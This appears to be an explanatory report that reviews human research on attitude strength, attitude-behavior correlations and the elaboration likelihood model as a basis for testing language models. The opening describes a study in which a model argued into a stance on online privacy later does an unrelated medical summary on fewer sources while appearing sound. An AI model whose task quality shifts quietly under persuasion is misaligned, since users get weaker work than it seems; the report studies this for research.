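# Human research on attitude strength and persuasion-to-behavior transfer as a model for tests of language models

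## What is an attitude, and how well does it predict what people do?

Attitude research is the branch of social psychology that studies how people come to see things as good or bad, how persuasion changes their minds, and whether they then act differently. Researchers have recently begun to ask the same questions about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In a typical test, someone argues a model into a position on a public controversy. Later in the same conversation, the model gets an unrelated task, and the researcher looks for differences in how it does the task.

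*Persuasion Propagation* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that adopts the view that individuals should look after their own online privacy without heavy government rules, and then has to summarize treatments for type 2 diabetes. The privacy argument is unrelated to medicine and contains no instructions for doing research. The summary could still rest on fewer sources than it would have without the argument, even if it looks sound.

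A model's output depends on its weights and its context window. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay fixed during a conversation. The context window is the text the model can use when it produces its next output, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents it has opened. Arguing with a model therefore changes only the context window. The full argument is usually still there when the model is given a new task, whereas a person has only what they remember of a debate. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights, so its effects carry over into every later conversation.

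For about ninety years, psychologists have studied how well people's attitudes predict their behavior, and much of that work has tried to explain why studies kept finding that people did not act on their attitudes.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

An attitude is a person's overall evaluation, favorable or unfavorable, of an object, person, group or policy. This shortens a definition by the psychologists Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken. In *Attitudes*, the introduction to a handbook of the field, Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues call that definition perhaps the most conventional one. They separate attitudes from beliefs, which concern how likely it is that a thing has some property. For example, someone who likes Coca-Cola has an attitude toward it, whereas thinking it is sweet is a belief. They also separate attitudes from feelings. A dieter who walks past a bakery may enjoy the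 smell and still be wary of the cookies. Behavior means overt action.

Older definitions counted a readiness to act as part of the attitude. Albarracin and Shavitt (2018) explain in *Attitudes and Attitude Change* that researchers dropped this part because liking a candidate, for example, does not guarantee a vote for that candidate, so researchers have to measure the link between attitude and behavior. Albarracin and Shavitt also think people most likely recall their evaluations in part and form them in part on the spot, from whatever is in front of them, so an attitude need not be fixed in memory.

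For language models, "stance" is a more cautious word than "attitude". It means the position a model gives when asked, whether or not the model has an underlying attitude.

Persuasion is communication that aims to change an attitude, called the target attitude. Attitudes on matters the message does not address are non-target attitudes. Spillover is a change in a non-target attitude or behavior caused by persuasion about something else. In this report, carryover is the corresponding effect in a model, where a stance from earlier in the conversation alters a later, unrelated task.

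Now suppose a town wants its residents to recycle. Someone might claim any of the following:

1. Residents who favor recycling recycle more than residents who do not.
2. If a leaflet makes a resident more favorable to recycling, that resident will recycle more.
3. If a leaflet makes a resident more favorable to recycling, that resident will also do something else differently, such as drive less.

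People easily move from one of these claims to the next, but evidence for the first gives little support to the others. If the council collects paper from a street every week, residents may both recycle more and feel more warmly about recycling, with neither causing the other. Or residents may start recycling because the bins arrive, and come to approve of it afterwards. Albarracin and colleagues treat attitudes and behavior as influencing each other. To establish the second claim, researchers have to change an attitude and then observe behavior. Leon Festinger complained that hardly anyone had done this in *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*, his presidential address to a division of the American Psychological Association in September 1963. He added that the few available results ran somewhat against expectations.

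The diabetes example is an extreme case of the third claim because diabetes, unlike driving, has no connection to recycling. Nearly all of the classic evidence concerns the first claim.

### LaPiere's hotels and Wicker's review

Between 1930 and 1932 Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford, traveled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Chinese people was open and backed by law. They visited 67 hotels, auto-camps and tourist homes, and 184 restaurants and cafes. Of these 251 establishments, one auto-camp turned them away. Six months after each visit LaPiere wrote to the proprietor and asked, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" Of the 128 who replied, 118 answered no, nine were unsure and one answered yes. He also collected 128 replies from places they had never visited, and 113 of those were no,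 so the visits seem to have made little difference to the answers.

This is poor evidence that attitudes have nothing to do with behavior, although many readers took it as proof. *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Frankfurt, collects the objections. A clerk or waiter served the couple, while an owner or manager may well have answered the letter. The couple were charming and well dressed and spoke English without an accent, which is probably not what a proprietor pictured in 1932. LaPiere, a white man, was usually with them, although they also got service 31 times in his absence. Writing "no" on a form avoids the awkwardness and lost income of turning away a paying guest in person. The letter also asked what the proprietor would do, which is an intention and not an evaluation.

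The study also has too little variation to test whether attitudes predict behavior. Almost everyone served the couple, and almost everyone who replied wrote no, so the study cannot show whether the more hostile proprietors behaved worse than the less hostile ones.

LaPiere thought of an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later readers therefore misunderstood him, and that the gap he found was between people's true attitudes, in his sense of the word, and their answers to a questionnaire. On that reading, his study was a warning about questionnaires, and it still holds up fairly well.

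Stronger evidence that attitudes predict behavior poorly came in 1969, when the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies that had measured both, on topics including ethnic groups, jobs and breastfeeding. Such studies report a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1. An r of 0 means that attitude has no linear relation to behavior, and an r of 1 means that it predicts behavior perfectly. Wicker found a few correlations as high as .60 and many near zero, with an average of about .15. He concluded that attitudes were considerably more likely to be unrelated or only slightly related to behavior than closely related to it.

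Frymier and Nadler (2017), in the textbook chapter *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, describe how critics responded to Wicker. The critics pointed out that he had relied mainly on laboratory experiments in artificial settings. Surveys of ordinary life often found stronger links between attitudes and behavior, and the strongest were in election studies, where people's attitudes toward the candidates were closely related to their votes. In 1976, Howard Schuman and Michael Johnson reviewed a wider set of studies in *Attitudes and behavior* and found that most showed a positive relationship. The relationships were large enough to suggest that real causes were at work, but too small for attitude answers to substitute for measuring behavior. After that, researchers mostly asked when attitudes predict behavior, rather than whether they do.

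### What a correlation of .4 amounts to

The figures people now tend to quote come from two later meta-analyses. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) combined 88 studies and found a mean correlation of .38 between attitudes and later behavior. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace, Paulson and colleagues, 2005) combined 797 studies and estimated a correlation of .41 for behavior of average difficulty that people felt average social pressure to perform. Pressure and difficulty both weaken the link, and the estimate dropped to .30 when both were one standard deviation above average. This helps explain the behavior of LaPiere's proprietors, since private opinions have less influence on what people do when the situation pushes everyone the same way.

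Kraus's average may slightly overstate how well attitudes predict behavior. Correlations in his set were higher when people reported their own behavior than when researchers measured it in other ways, and people who have just praised recycling on a questionnaire have a reason to remember themselves as recycling.

To see what .4 means, take 200 people, half of them favorable to some action and half unfavorable, and suppose that half of the 200 go on to do it. A correlation of .4 then looks like this:

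| | Act | Do not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Unfavorable | 30 | 70 | 100 |

If you guessed each person's behavior from their attitude, you would be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. That is useful, but 60 of the 200 people would still do the opposite of what their attitude suggests. With Wicker's average correlation of .15, about 57 or 58 of the favorable group would act, as would 42 or 43 of the unfavorable group.

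The even split matters because if only 20 of the 200 people act, the correlation cannot reach .4. Even if all 20 came from the favorable group, it would be .33, and 80 of the 100 favorable people would still have done nothing. The correlation is similarly limited when nearly everybody acts. This may partly explain a result in *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, an analysis of five surveys on environmental behavior. The average correlation was .54, but correlations were weaker for extremely easy and extremely difficult acts, which the analysis attributes more to method than to psychology. So it is not quite settled how far difficulty itself weakens the link.

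The correlation of .4 also allows a rough estimate of how much persuasion might change behavior. Albarracin and Shavitt put the typical effect of a message or intervention on attitudes at about 0.22 standard deviations, which is small. If the whole correlation is causal and a newly changed attitude affects behavior as much as an old one, both generous assumptions, behavior would change by 0.22 × 0.4, or about 0.09 standard deviations. For an act that half of people already perform, that is a rise from 50 percent to a little over 54. An experiment would need roughly 2,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. This estimate concerns behavior on the same subject as the message, and it is a reasonable starting expectation for the separate literature of experiments that change attitudes and then measure behavior.

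### Matching the attitude to the act

Much of the disappointment before 1969 came from measuring an attitude toward something broad, such as an ethnic group or the environment, and then observing one particular act on one occasion. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) proposed describing both the attitude and the behavior by four elements: the action, its target, its context and its time. They reviewed the published studies and found strong relations only where at least the action and the target matched. The compatibility principle states that attitudes predict behavior best when researchers measure both at the same level of generality and for the same four elements.

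Mismatches are easy to produce without noticing. *Lecture 02*, notes for a social psychology course at the University of Notre Dame, gives several examples. Without being inconsistent, a person can oppose selling cocaine but be willing to use it, since the target is the same but the action differs. A person can also consistently think drinking is fine on an evening at home but wrong before driving, where only the context differs.

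The standard demonstration concerns birth control. Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, followed 244 married women in a midwestern American city for two years and recorded, among other things, whether they used oral contraceptives. At the start they had asked for the women's attitudes in increasingly specific terms. Frymier and Nadler reproduce the correlations with actual use:

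| Attitude toward | Correlation with pill use over two years |
|---|---|
| Birth control | .08 |
| Birth control pills | .32 |
| Using birth control pills | .53 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | .57 |

The women and the behavior were the same for every question, yet a researcher who had asked only the first would have concluded, as Wicker did, that attitudes hardly matter. Most of the gain comes from matching the target and then the action. Matching the time as well adds little more, which fits what Ajzen and Fishbein found across the literature. Factors other than matching also mattered. Davidson and Jaccard found weaker relations over two years than over one, and weaker relations when the outcome depended on events outside the woman's control.

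Kraus's meta-analysis points the same way. The difference between studies with matched and unmatched measures was the largest of the differences in method that Kraus reports, about the size of the gap between a correlation of .15 and one of .55. (Some features of the attitude itself, such as how certain the person is of it, made a large difference too.)

In the diabetes example, the model's stance is about online privacy and government rules, while the behavior is how many medical sources it consults, so the action, target and context all differ. In Davidson and Jaccard's data, even a general attitude on the same subject as the behavior correlated with it at only .08. The human evidence therefore gives no reason to expect a stance on privacy, as such, to predict anything about a search for diabetes drugs. If the model's behavior does change, explanations that don't depend on the content of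 the stance should be considered early. For example, a long argument in the context window might change how a model works, whatever the argument is about.

### One act or many

A general attitude can predict behavior when that behavior is measured across many acts. Somebody who cares about the environment may recycle, take the bus or sign petitions, and which of these they do depends on whether they own a car, whether someone comes to the door with a petition, and what else is happening that week. Adding up many such acts tends to cancel out the effects of these circumstances and leave the effect of the attitude.

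Weigel and Newman (1976), in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, tested this in a medium-sized town. They measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents and gave each of them chances to do various environmentally friendly things over the next eight months. The attitude measure correlated .29 on average with each single act and .62 with an index that combined all the acts. With only 44 people, the true correlation for the index could plausibly be anywhere from about .40 to .77, but the higher correlation for the index is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

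If an attitude correlates r with each of k acts, and the acts correlate c with one another, then the attitude's correlation with their sum is

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × c).

With r = .29, ten acts and c = .15, this comes to .60. The gain is largest when the acts are only weakly correlated with each other, because each one then adds new information. If they all correlated perfectly (c = 1), the attitude would predict their sum no better than it predicts a single act.

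Part of the trouble with single acts is that they are unreliable measures. Reliability, in the technical sense, is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences and not random error. It runs from 0 to 1, and one can estimate it by measuring the same people twice and correlating the results. Random error in either measure drags the observed correlation toward zero, by a known amount:

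observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the attitude measure × reliability of the behavior measure).

Suppose the true correlation between an attitude and a behavior is .60, the attitude questionnaire has a reliability of .80, and the researcher observes the behavior only once, with a reliability of .50. The observed correlation is then .60 × √(.80 × .50) = .38, which happens to equal Kraus's average. A moderate observed correlation can therefore come from a strong true one, although we can't conclude that the true correlation behind Kraus's average is .60, because the average alone doesn't tell us the reliabilities. If the researcher observes the behavior often enough to raise its reliability to .85, the observed correlation rises to .49, even though the people haven't changed.

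The formula gives zero when there is no relation to find, but it does mean that a weak result from a noisy measure is hard to interpret, and the behavior of language models is noisy. Jeong and colleagues note that a model that searches, picks sources and decides when to stop will do so differently from one run to the next, and that stable estimates often take many repeated runs. Repeated measurements are easier to get from models than from people. Weigel and Newman needed eight months to collect a handful of acts from each resident, and could not have repeated any of those observations under identical conditions. A researcher can give a model the same conversation and the same task fifty times and average the results.

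## What makes some attitudes guide later behavior better than others?

Two residents may both rate recycling 6 out of 7 on a questionnaire, yet only one of them recycles. Missing bins and noisy measurement can explain some of these cases. In others, the attitudes may differ in a way the rating doesn't capture. For example, one resident is sure of the answer and has given it for years, while the other picked a number to finish the form. Psychologists call this a difference in attitude strength.

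*Attitude strength and consumer behavior* (Siev and Petty, 2026) defines attitude strength as the degree to which an attitude lasts, resists change and influences thought and behavior. These are all consequences of a strong attitude. To test directly whether a resident's attitude toward recycling is strong, a researcher would have to ask about it again some months later, argue against it, see how the resident judges a news report about recycling, and check what the resident puts in the bin.

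Observing these consequences directly is slow, so researchers look for features they can measure beforehand that tend to accompany them. Conner, Wilding and Norman (2022), in *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability*, call these features predictors to distinguish them from strength itself, and cite reviews that list seven and eleven of them. The table covers the predictors that matter most for behavior.

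| Feature | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Confidence that one's evaluation is right | The person's own rating |
| Importance | How much the person cares about the matter | The person's own rating |
| Knowledge | How much the person knows about it | A quiz, a list of known facts, or a rating of how well informed the person feels |
| Accessibility | How easily the attitude comes to mind | Time taken to answer a question about it |
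| Direct experience | Having tried the thing instead of hearing about it | Experimenters let some people try it and describe it to others |
| Ambivalence | Seeing both good and bad in it | Separate ratings of the good and the bad, or a rating of how torn the person feels |
| Agreement between thought and feeling | Finding it as pleasant as one thinks it useful | The gap between the two ratings |
| Stability | Little change over time | The same question on two occasions |

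Stability is in the table, although lasting is part of the definition, because researchers also use it to predict behavior.

Ambivalence takes some arithmetic. Cooke (2002), in *Moderation of cognition-behaviour consistency by properties of cognition*, gives the usual formula, where P is how much good a person sees in something and N is how much bad:

ambivalence = (P + N) / 2 − |P − N|.

On scales from 0 to 4, someone who sees a lot of good and a lot of bad (4 and 4) scores 4 for ambivalence. Someone who sees a little of both (1 and 1) scores 1, and someone who sees only good (4 and 0) scores −2. The gap between thought and feeling is simpler and covers more cases. If a person rates face masks 7 out of 7 for usefulness and 4, the midpoint, for pleasantness, the gap is 3, but there is no ambivalence between thought and feeling because neither rating is negative. Conner and his coauthors found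 in earlier research that this gap predicted how well attitudes matched behavior better than ambivalence between thought and feeling did. If that is right, a lukewarm feeling can weaken an attitude even when it doesn't conflict with what the person thinks.

These features don't form a single measure of strength. Cooke describes a study by John Bassili in which people's ratings of their own attitudes, such as how certain or important they were, tended to correlate. Measures taken from the answers themselves, such as their speed, formed a separate group. Another analysis needed five factors to describe ten features. So a person who claims to be certain may still be slow to answer, and a study that measures only one feature may miss what the others would show. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of the field, recommends measuring each property both by its structure and by what people report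 about it.

### What happens with brand-new attitudes

On familiar topics, it is hard to tell whether these features affect behavior. Someone who has recycled for years will probably answer a question about recycling quickly and will probably keep recycling out of habit, so the quick answer would predict the behavior without having helped to cause it.

*Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, a 2006 meta-analysis by Glasman and Albarracín, got around this by including only studies of new attitudes. Participants first learned about something unfamiliar, such as a type of puzzle, a candy bar or a planned parking fee, then reported their attitude toward it and later had a chance to act. Glasman and Albarracín excluded studies of real political candidates and well-known products, studies that measured only intentions, and studies in which the behavior came first. From more than 25,000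 database records, they kept 29 reports, which contained 41 studies and 128 conditions (groups of participants treated alike), with 4,598 people in all.

The average correlation between attitude and behavior was .52, well above Kraus's .38. But most of these studies used closely matched measures, and Kraus found almost the same correlation in studies that did so. Other features of the studies also favored a high correlation. Nearly all took place in laboratories with college students, and participants faced no obstacles to the behavior. The behavior followed the attitude question immediately in 44% of conditions and within about two weeks in the rest.

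Glasman and Albarracín then examined which features were associated with higher correlations between attitude and behavior. They compared all the studies with one another, and they compared conditions within the same report, which removes differences between laboratories. In the table below, the middle columns show the average attitude–behavior correlation when a feature was low or absent and when it was high or present. The last column shows the within-report correlation between the feature and the size of the attitude–behavior correlation.

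| Feature of the new attitude | Low or absent | High or present | Within reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | .55 | .59 | .40 |
| Stability | .53 | .59 | .66 |
| Direct experience | .52 | .41 | .83 |
| Repeated expression of the attitude | .48 | .59 | .24 |
| Confidence | .52 | .59 | .44 |
| Close tie to beliefs about what the act would lead to | .55 | .64 | .50 |
| One-sided information | .43 | .55 | .12 |

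In the last column, the .66 for stability means that when a report had several conditions, those with more stable attitudes usually had higher attitude–behavior correlations. It doesn't measure how much higher. Some reports had only three conditions, and three points can fall nearly on a line by chance, so the .83 for direct experience is less impressive than it looks.

Accessibility and confidence made a significant difference only in comparisons within the same report. For accessibility, this is because people took under a second on average to answer in some experiments and about three seconds in others, so a response time that counted as fast in one laboratory was slow in another.

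Surprisingly, direct experience was associated with *weaker* prediction of behavior across studies. Glasman and Albarracín attribute this to other features of those studies. For example, people who played freely with puzzles formed both good and bad impressions, and many then reported an attitude that had little to do with the later task. Once the analysis accounted for one-sidedness and relevance to behavior, the effect of experience became positive. Among attitudes relevant to the behavior, those based on experience correlated .59 with it, compared with .48 for the others. The practical advice is to let people try a new candy, which they will probably like, but to be cautious about having them try a new condom that protects better but feels worse. A message with controlled content may produce a more predictive attitude toward the condom.

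Attitudes predicted behavior better when they were relevant to it. New attitudes toward an action predicted it better than new attitudes toward an object did (.58 against .44), consistent with the compatibility principle. Attitudes were also more predictive when people had been thinking about the object in a way that suited the later situation. In some experiments, participants concentrated on how much they enjoyed some puzzles, then either played with them or used them to practice for a test. Enjoyment is a good guide to play but a poor one to practice. The average correlation between attitude and behavior was .56 when the focus matched the behavior and .23 when they clashed.

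### Two paths from attitude to act

Glasman and Albarracín propose two explanations for why these features matter. In the first, a person facing a choice retrieves an evaluation from memory. Expressing an attitude several times, or having tried the thing it is about, makes the evaluation easier to retrieve, so it is more likely to come to mind when the person decides.

On the second route, the person forms a new evaluation from whatever comes to mind at the time, so the earlier attitude predicts the act only if the new evaluation matches it. Nearly half the conditions concerned a plan for compulsory final exams. A student who heard only objections to the plan will probably think of objections again when voting, and so vote no, but a student who heard both sides might have been thinking of the drawbacks when filling in the questionnaire and of the benefits when voting. Information about the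 consequences of the act helps for a similar reason, since it is still relevant when the person has to act. Confidence also helps, because people who are sure of an attitude have less reason to reconsider the question.

Some evidence suggests that attitudes come to guide behavior by two different routes, one through accessibility and one through stability. Accessibility and stability were almost unrelated within reports (.06). Repeated expression was strongly associated with accessibility (.77), while one-sided information was associated with stability (.42) and had no detectable relation to accessibility. But the routes also seem to overlap. Repeated expression was also associated with more stable attitudes, and when Glasman and Albarracín added stability to the analysis, repetition had no separate link to the attitude–behavior correlation. Accessibility may therefore help largely by keeping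 attitudes stable.

The two routes explain the findings well, but the evidence is too limited to establish them. The two tests of the accessibility route used three reports each. Some of the correlations behind the stability route came from six conditions and 90 people, and too few studies had measured both accessibility and stability to test the whole scheme. The features also varied between studies for reasons nobody controlled.

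### Where the reviews agree and disagree

Kraus had already found that attitudes predicted behavior better when they were certain, stable, accessible, based on direct experience, or in agreement with feelings. Cooke and Sheeran (2004), in *Moderation of cognition-intention and cognition-behaviour relations*, combined 44 studies and found the same for those five features and for low ambivalence. The exception was involvement, or how personally relevant people found the issue. Cooke's thesis gives the figures for the attitude–behavior correlation:

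| Feature | Weaker group | Stronger group | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | −.01 | .65 | 3 |
| Agreement between thought and feeling | .13 | .54 | 6 |
| Certainty | .08 | .46 | 4 |
| Low ambivalence | .32 | .52 | 6 |
| Direct experience | .31 | .43 | 10 |
| Accessibility | .50 | .61 | 10 |
| Involvement | .44 | .47 | 2 |

Cooke and Sheeran concluded that stability mattered most. For attitudes, that result depends heavily on one study, Davidson and Jaccard's survey of contraceptive use. Attitudes correlated .73 with behavior among women whose attitudes stayed the same, and −.24 among women whose attitudes changed. Of the other two tests, one favored stability and one, with 24 people in each group, went slightly the other way. Without the contraception study, the average correlations would be about .40 and .19, which is still a respectable gap but no longer stands out from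 the rest of the table. The stability studies also measured behavior after 22 weeks on average, while most of the others measured it in less than two. Cooke thinks this delay worked against stability, since predictions tend to get worse over time. The delay could also have favored stability, because it gave unstable attitudes more time to change.

The evidence on intentions is firmer. An intention is an instruction to oneself to do something, and is closer to the act than an attitude is. In *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, Conner and Norman (2022) apply the idea of strength to intentions. Strong intentions, like strong attitudes, last, resist change, affect how people process information, and guide behavior. They cite seven studies of physical activity in which stable intentions correlated .60 with behavior and unstable ones .27. In Cooke's ten tests, which covered several behaviors,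 the corresponding correlations were .69 and .30.

The reviews don't settle whether attitudes that people consider important guide behavior better. Franc's *Attitude Strength and Attitude-Behavior Domain* found that attitudes' power to predict behavior depended on how certain people were and how well their beliefs agreed with their overall evaluation, but not on importance. Conner and his coauthors found that importance was the best predictor of how closely behavior followed attitudes. They surveyed 477 British adults three times, a month apart, starting in December 2020, about six precautions against COVID-19, such as wearing masks and keeping a distance. Six of the eight attitude features they studied affected the link between attitude and behavior when tested one at a time. When the features were tested together, only importance and the gap between thought and feeling had an effect, and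 only importance did once the analysis also took stability into account.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. Cooke's null result for involvement comes from two tests with about 100 people in each group, too few to rule out a true gap of around .2. Involvement also differs somewhat from importance, since an issue can affect someone who cares little about it. The COVID-19 survey compared several behaviors within each person, while the earlier studies mostly compared different people on one behavior. The survey's result may therefore reflect which precautions people prioritized when they couldn't keep up all six. Glasman and Albarracín did find that new attitudes predicted behavior better when the issue had at least some bearing on people's own goals. They interpreted this mainly as a sign that those people had thought harder about the issue, and such thought, or elaboration,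 is itself a source of attitude strength.

Certainty and ambivalence also have a mixed record. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol note in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* that neither has consistently predicted which opinions last, and they treat the effect of each as depending on the other. Siev and Petty describe conditions under which the usual effects of certainty and ambivalence on behavior reverse. The 2023 review suggests this might happen because people who find their own doubts threatening may act to restore their certainty, and a weak attitude can then lead to more extreme behavior than a strong one.

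### Asking the question changes the answer's effect

Researchers make an attitude more accessible by asking people to express it several times. In a 1982 experiment with puzzles, Russell Fazio and colleagues found that attitudes correlated .47 with later choices among people who had expressed them repeatedly and .22 among people who had expressed them once. With about 40 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Cooke combined this result with two similar tests and found correlations of .56 and .41, respectively, a difference just short of statistical significance. Glasman and Albarracín found a gap of about the same size.

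If asking several times strengthens the link between attitude and behavior, asking once may do so too. Every condition in Glasman and Albarracín's analysis included at least one attitude question, since the correlation could not be computed without one. Their correlation of .52 therefore comes from people who recently had to decide what they thought, and it could be lower for people who were never asked. Asking a language model for its stance before a task may also strengthen the link, because the model's answer stays in its context window.

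Asking a related question first can also make intentions better predictors of behavior. Conner and Norman report studies in which some people answered a question about how much they would regret not doing something before they answered one about their intentions. Their intentions predicted visits to a sports center and attendance at cervical screening better than other people's did. Asking about regret after intentions did not have this effect. The studies measured visits and attendance objectively, so better self-reporting can't explain the difference.

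Other questions weaken the link. In some of the exam studies, students heard arguments against the exams and then rated possible benefits they were unlikely to have thought of. Their attitudes predicted their votes less well than those of students who weren't asked, presumably because the questions had exposed them to arguments for the exams.

Asking a question can also change the behavior itself, whether or not it changes the correlation between attitude and behavior. If a survey reminds people to go for screening, more of them may go, including some who were unenthusiastic about it. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis of this effect. Researchers can detect it by asking the question of a random half of the participants and comparing the behavior of the two halves. A change in the correlation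 is harder to detect, because the people who weren't asked have no attitude score. The best available comparison is between asking one question and asking several, or between different question orders.

### Does "strong" only mean "predictive"?

Someone might object that the subject is circular. If strong attitudes are defined as those that influence behavior, then the claim that they influence behavior is true by definition, and a strong attitude can't explain why somebody recycled.

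It is circular to call an attitude strong because it guides behavior and then say it guides behavior because it is strong. Most of the research avoids this by measuring the two separately. For example, the claim that people who answer quickly act more in line with their answers could turn out to be false. Some claims of this kind have failed. In the COVID-19 survey, how much thought people said they had given to a precaution predicted neither how stable their attitudes were nor how well they acted on them. In Cooke's experiment on donating food through a website, neither accessibility nor direct experience made attitudes or intentions better predictors of donating.

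An attitude can have one of the consequences in the definition without having the others, so it is informative when one feature is associated with several of them. Cooke found that people with stable intentions later recognized more information relevant to those intentions. In another experiment, changing the rating scale shifted the answers of people with unstable intentions but not those of people with stable ones. Neither result follows from the fact that stable intentions predict behavior.

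Stability comes closest to being a circular explanation. If a woman changes her mind about the pill after the first interview, she no longer holds the recorded attitude when she acts, so there is little reason to expect it to predict her behavior. The negative correlation among the women who changed is roughly what we would expect if they acted on their new attitudes. Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring stability first and behavior afterwards. In the donation experiment, Cooke measured intentions twice, two weeks apart, and donations two weeks after that. Stable intentions still predicted donations better than less stable ones (.73 against .40, with 24 people in each group). Circularity is less likely to explain the effect of importance in the COVID-19 survey, because the effect remained after Conner and his coauthors controlled for the stability of each attitude.

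## Does it matter how the attitude was produced?

A town that wants more recycling could send residents a leaflet giving reasons to recycle, or it could put up posters of a popular footballer holding a green bin. Even if each raised the average resident's rating of recycling from 4 to 5 out of 7, the best-known psychological theory of persuasion predicts that the leaflet would have more effect on what people do next month, provided they read it and thought about the reasons.

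### The elaboration likelihood model

The American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed this theory from the late 1970s on and set it out in full in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). By then, research on persuasion had produced many conflicting results. Messages from experts, for example, were more persuasive than other messages in some experiments, equally persuasive in others, and less persuasive in a few. Petty and Cacioppo had at first wanted to explain only why some attitude changes last and others fade, but they came to think that the same explanation would account for many of these conflicts.

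They assume that people want their attitudes to be correct but can't examine every message they receive. How hard a person thinks about a message depends on motivation and ability. People are more motivated when the matter affects them personally. Some people also enjoy thinking more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition and measure with statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun." Ability depends on how much the person already knows, how clear the message is, and whether something distracts them. Careful thought takes both motivation and ability, so someone who cares a lot about a tax reform but can't follow the arguments may simply trust whoever proposed it.

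Elaboration is thinking about the content of a message. Strictly, it means adding something to the message, such as by checking a claim against what one already knows or working out what follows from it. It differs from effort in general. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a text with irrelevant labels scattered through it, which would take more effort to read but leave readers less able to judge its arguments.

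Elaboration varies continuously, from no thought at all to close scrutiny of every argument, and Petty and Cacioppo named a route for each end. On the central route, people examine the arguments and change their minds because most of their thoughts about them are favorable. On the peripheral route, they respond to a simple cue, such as the source's status or a pleasant picture. Petty and Cacioppo compare this to a multiple-choice exam in which one student has studied and works out each answer, while another hasn't and relies on rules such as "the first option is seldom right". The second student may think hard, but not about the subject of the exam. Most real persuasion falls between these extremes, and the theory predicts that cues matter more when people examine the arguments less closely.

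### Why the same variable can help or hurt

The theory explains the conflicting results about experts by allowing one variable to affect persuasion in several ways. People who are hardly thinking may take a source's expertise as a cue to agree, because experts are usually right. In other circumstances, people may read a message closely because an expert wrote it. If the arguments are weak, the expert will then be less persuasive than an unknown writer with the same arguments, because people would have read the unknown writer's message less closely.

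Expertise can also bias people's thoughts, so that they look for reasons to agree. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish this from relatively objective thinking, though both can follow the central route. A couple comparing mortgages want the best loan and don't care which bank offers it, so whether an argument persuades them should depend on how good it is. Parents wondering whether their child is a delinquent do care what the answer is, and they may think long and hard but mostly come up with thoughts on one side.

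Whether something counts as an argument or a cue also depends on the audience. Petty and Cacioppo describe an imaginary cigarette advertisement with a couple riding through mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. A teenage smoker who wants to look rugged may treat the scenery as a reason to choose the brand, while a nonsmoker over fifty may just find the picture pleasant. The list could give an older smoker useful information about tar, but a teenage nonsmoker may notice only that it is long.

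Briñol and Petty (2015), in *Elaboration and Validation Processes*, add that a source can affect how much people trust their own thoughts. In one experiment, participants read strong arguments for phosphate detergents, and only afterwards learned that the information came from a government consumer agency or from a phosphate manufacturer. Those told it came from the agency had more confidence in their thoughts and were more persuaded. The source can't have changed how carefully they read, since they learned of it after they had finished.

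A theory with this many possibilities can explain almost any result after the fact. To test it, researchers have to predict how much participants will think, then vary something whose effect depends on how much they think.

### The standard experiment

Researchers usually measure how much people thought about a message by writing two versions of it, one with strong arguments and one with weak arguments for the same proposition. They test the arguments beforehand, classing those that mostly produce favorable thoughts as strong and those that mostly produce objections as weak. People who examine the message should respond very differently to the two versions, while people who barely read it should respond about the same. A larger difference in responses therefore indicates more thought.

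Briñol and Petty describe an early example by Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman. Students read a proposal for a new exam at their university. Some learned that the exam would start the following year and so affect them, and others learned that it would start in ten years. The experimenters also varied the strength of the arguments and the expertise of the source.

| | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
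|---|---|---|
| Strong rather than weak arguments | More persuasion | No difference |
| Expert rather than non-expert source | No difference | More persuasion |

Distraction reduces people's ability to think about a message, much as a distant starting date reduces their motivation to do so. In a 1976 experiment, distracting people made strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive, presumably because it interrupted favorable thoughts in the first case and objections in the second. The experiment had to include both kinds of argument, because with only strong ones distraction would have seemed to protect people from persuasion, and with only weak ones it would have seemed to make them gullible. Repeating a message has the opposite effect to distraction, since it gives people more chances to think about the message.

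Shelly Chaiken reached similar results with a related theory, which distinguishes systematic from heuristic thinking. In one experiment (Chaiken, 1980), people who cared about the issue were slightly more persuaded by five arguments from an unlikable speaker than by one argument from a likable speaker. People who cared less were clearly more persuaded by the likable speaker's single argument. Chaiken also found support for the prediction that opinion change lasts longer when it comes from the content of a message than from the speaker.

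These experiments show how to measure whether people are thinking about arguments, but they can't explain what makes an argument good, because the researchers defined an argument's strength by how people reacted to it.

### Comparing equal changes

According to the theory's last postulate, the part most relevant to later behavior, attitude changes that come mostly from thinking about arguments should last longer, resist attack better and predict behavior better than changes that come mostly from cues.

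Petty and Cacioppo give several reasons. Someone who evaluates seven arguments about immigration has to call up what they already think about immigration again and again, which makes the attitude easier to recall and ties it more firmly to other things they know. They then have material with which to answer an opponent. They may also notice that they have thought hard, and become more confident as a result. In the terms used for attitude strength, elaboration should make an attitude more accessible, more stable and more certain. (Some researchers also expect change of this kind to spread further to related beliefs.)

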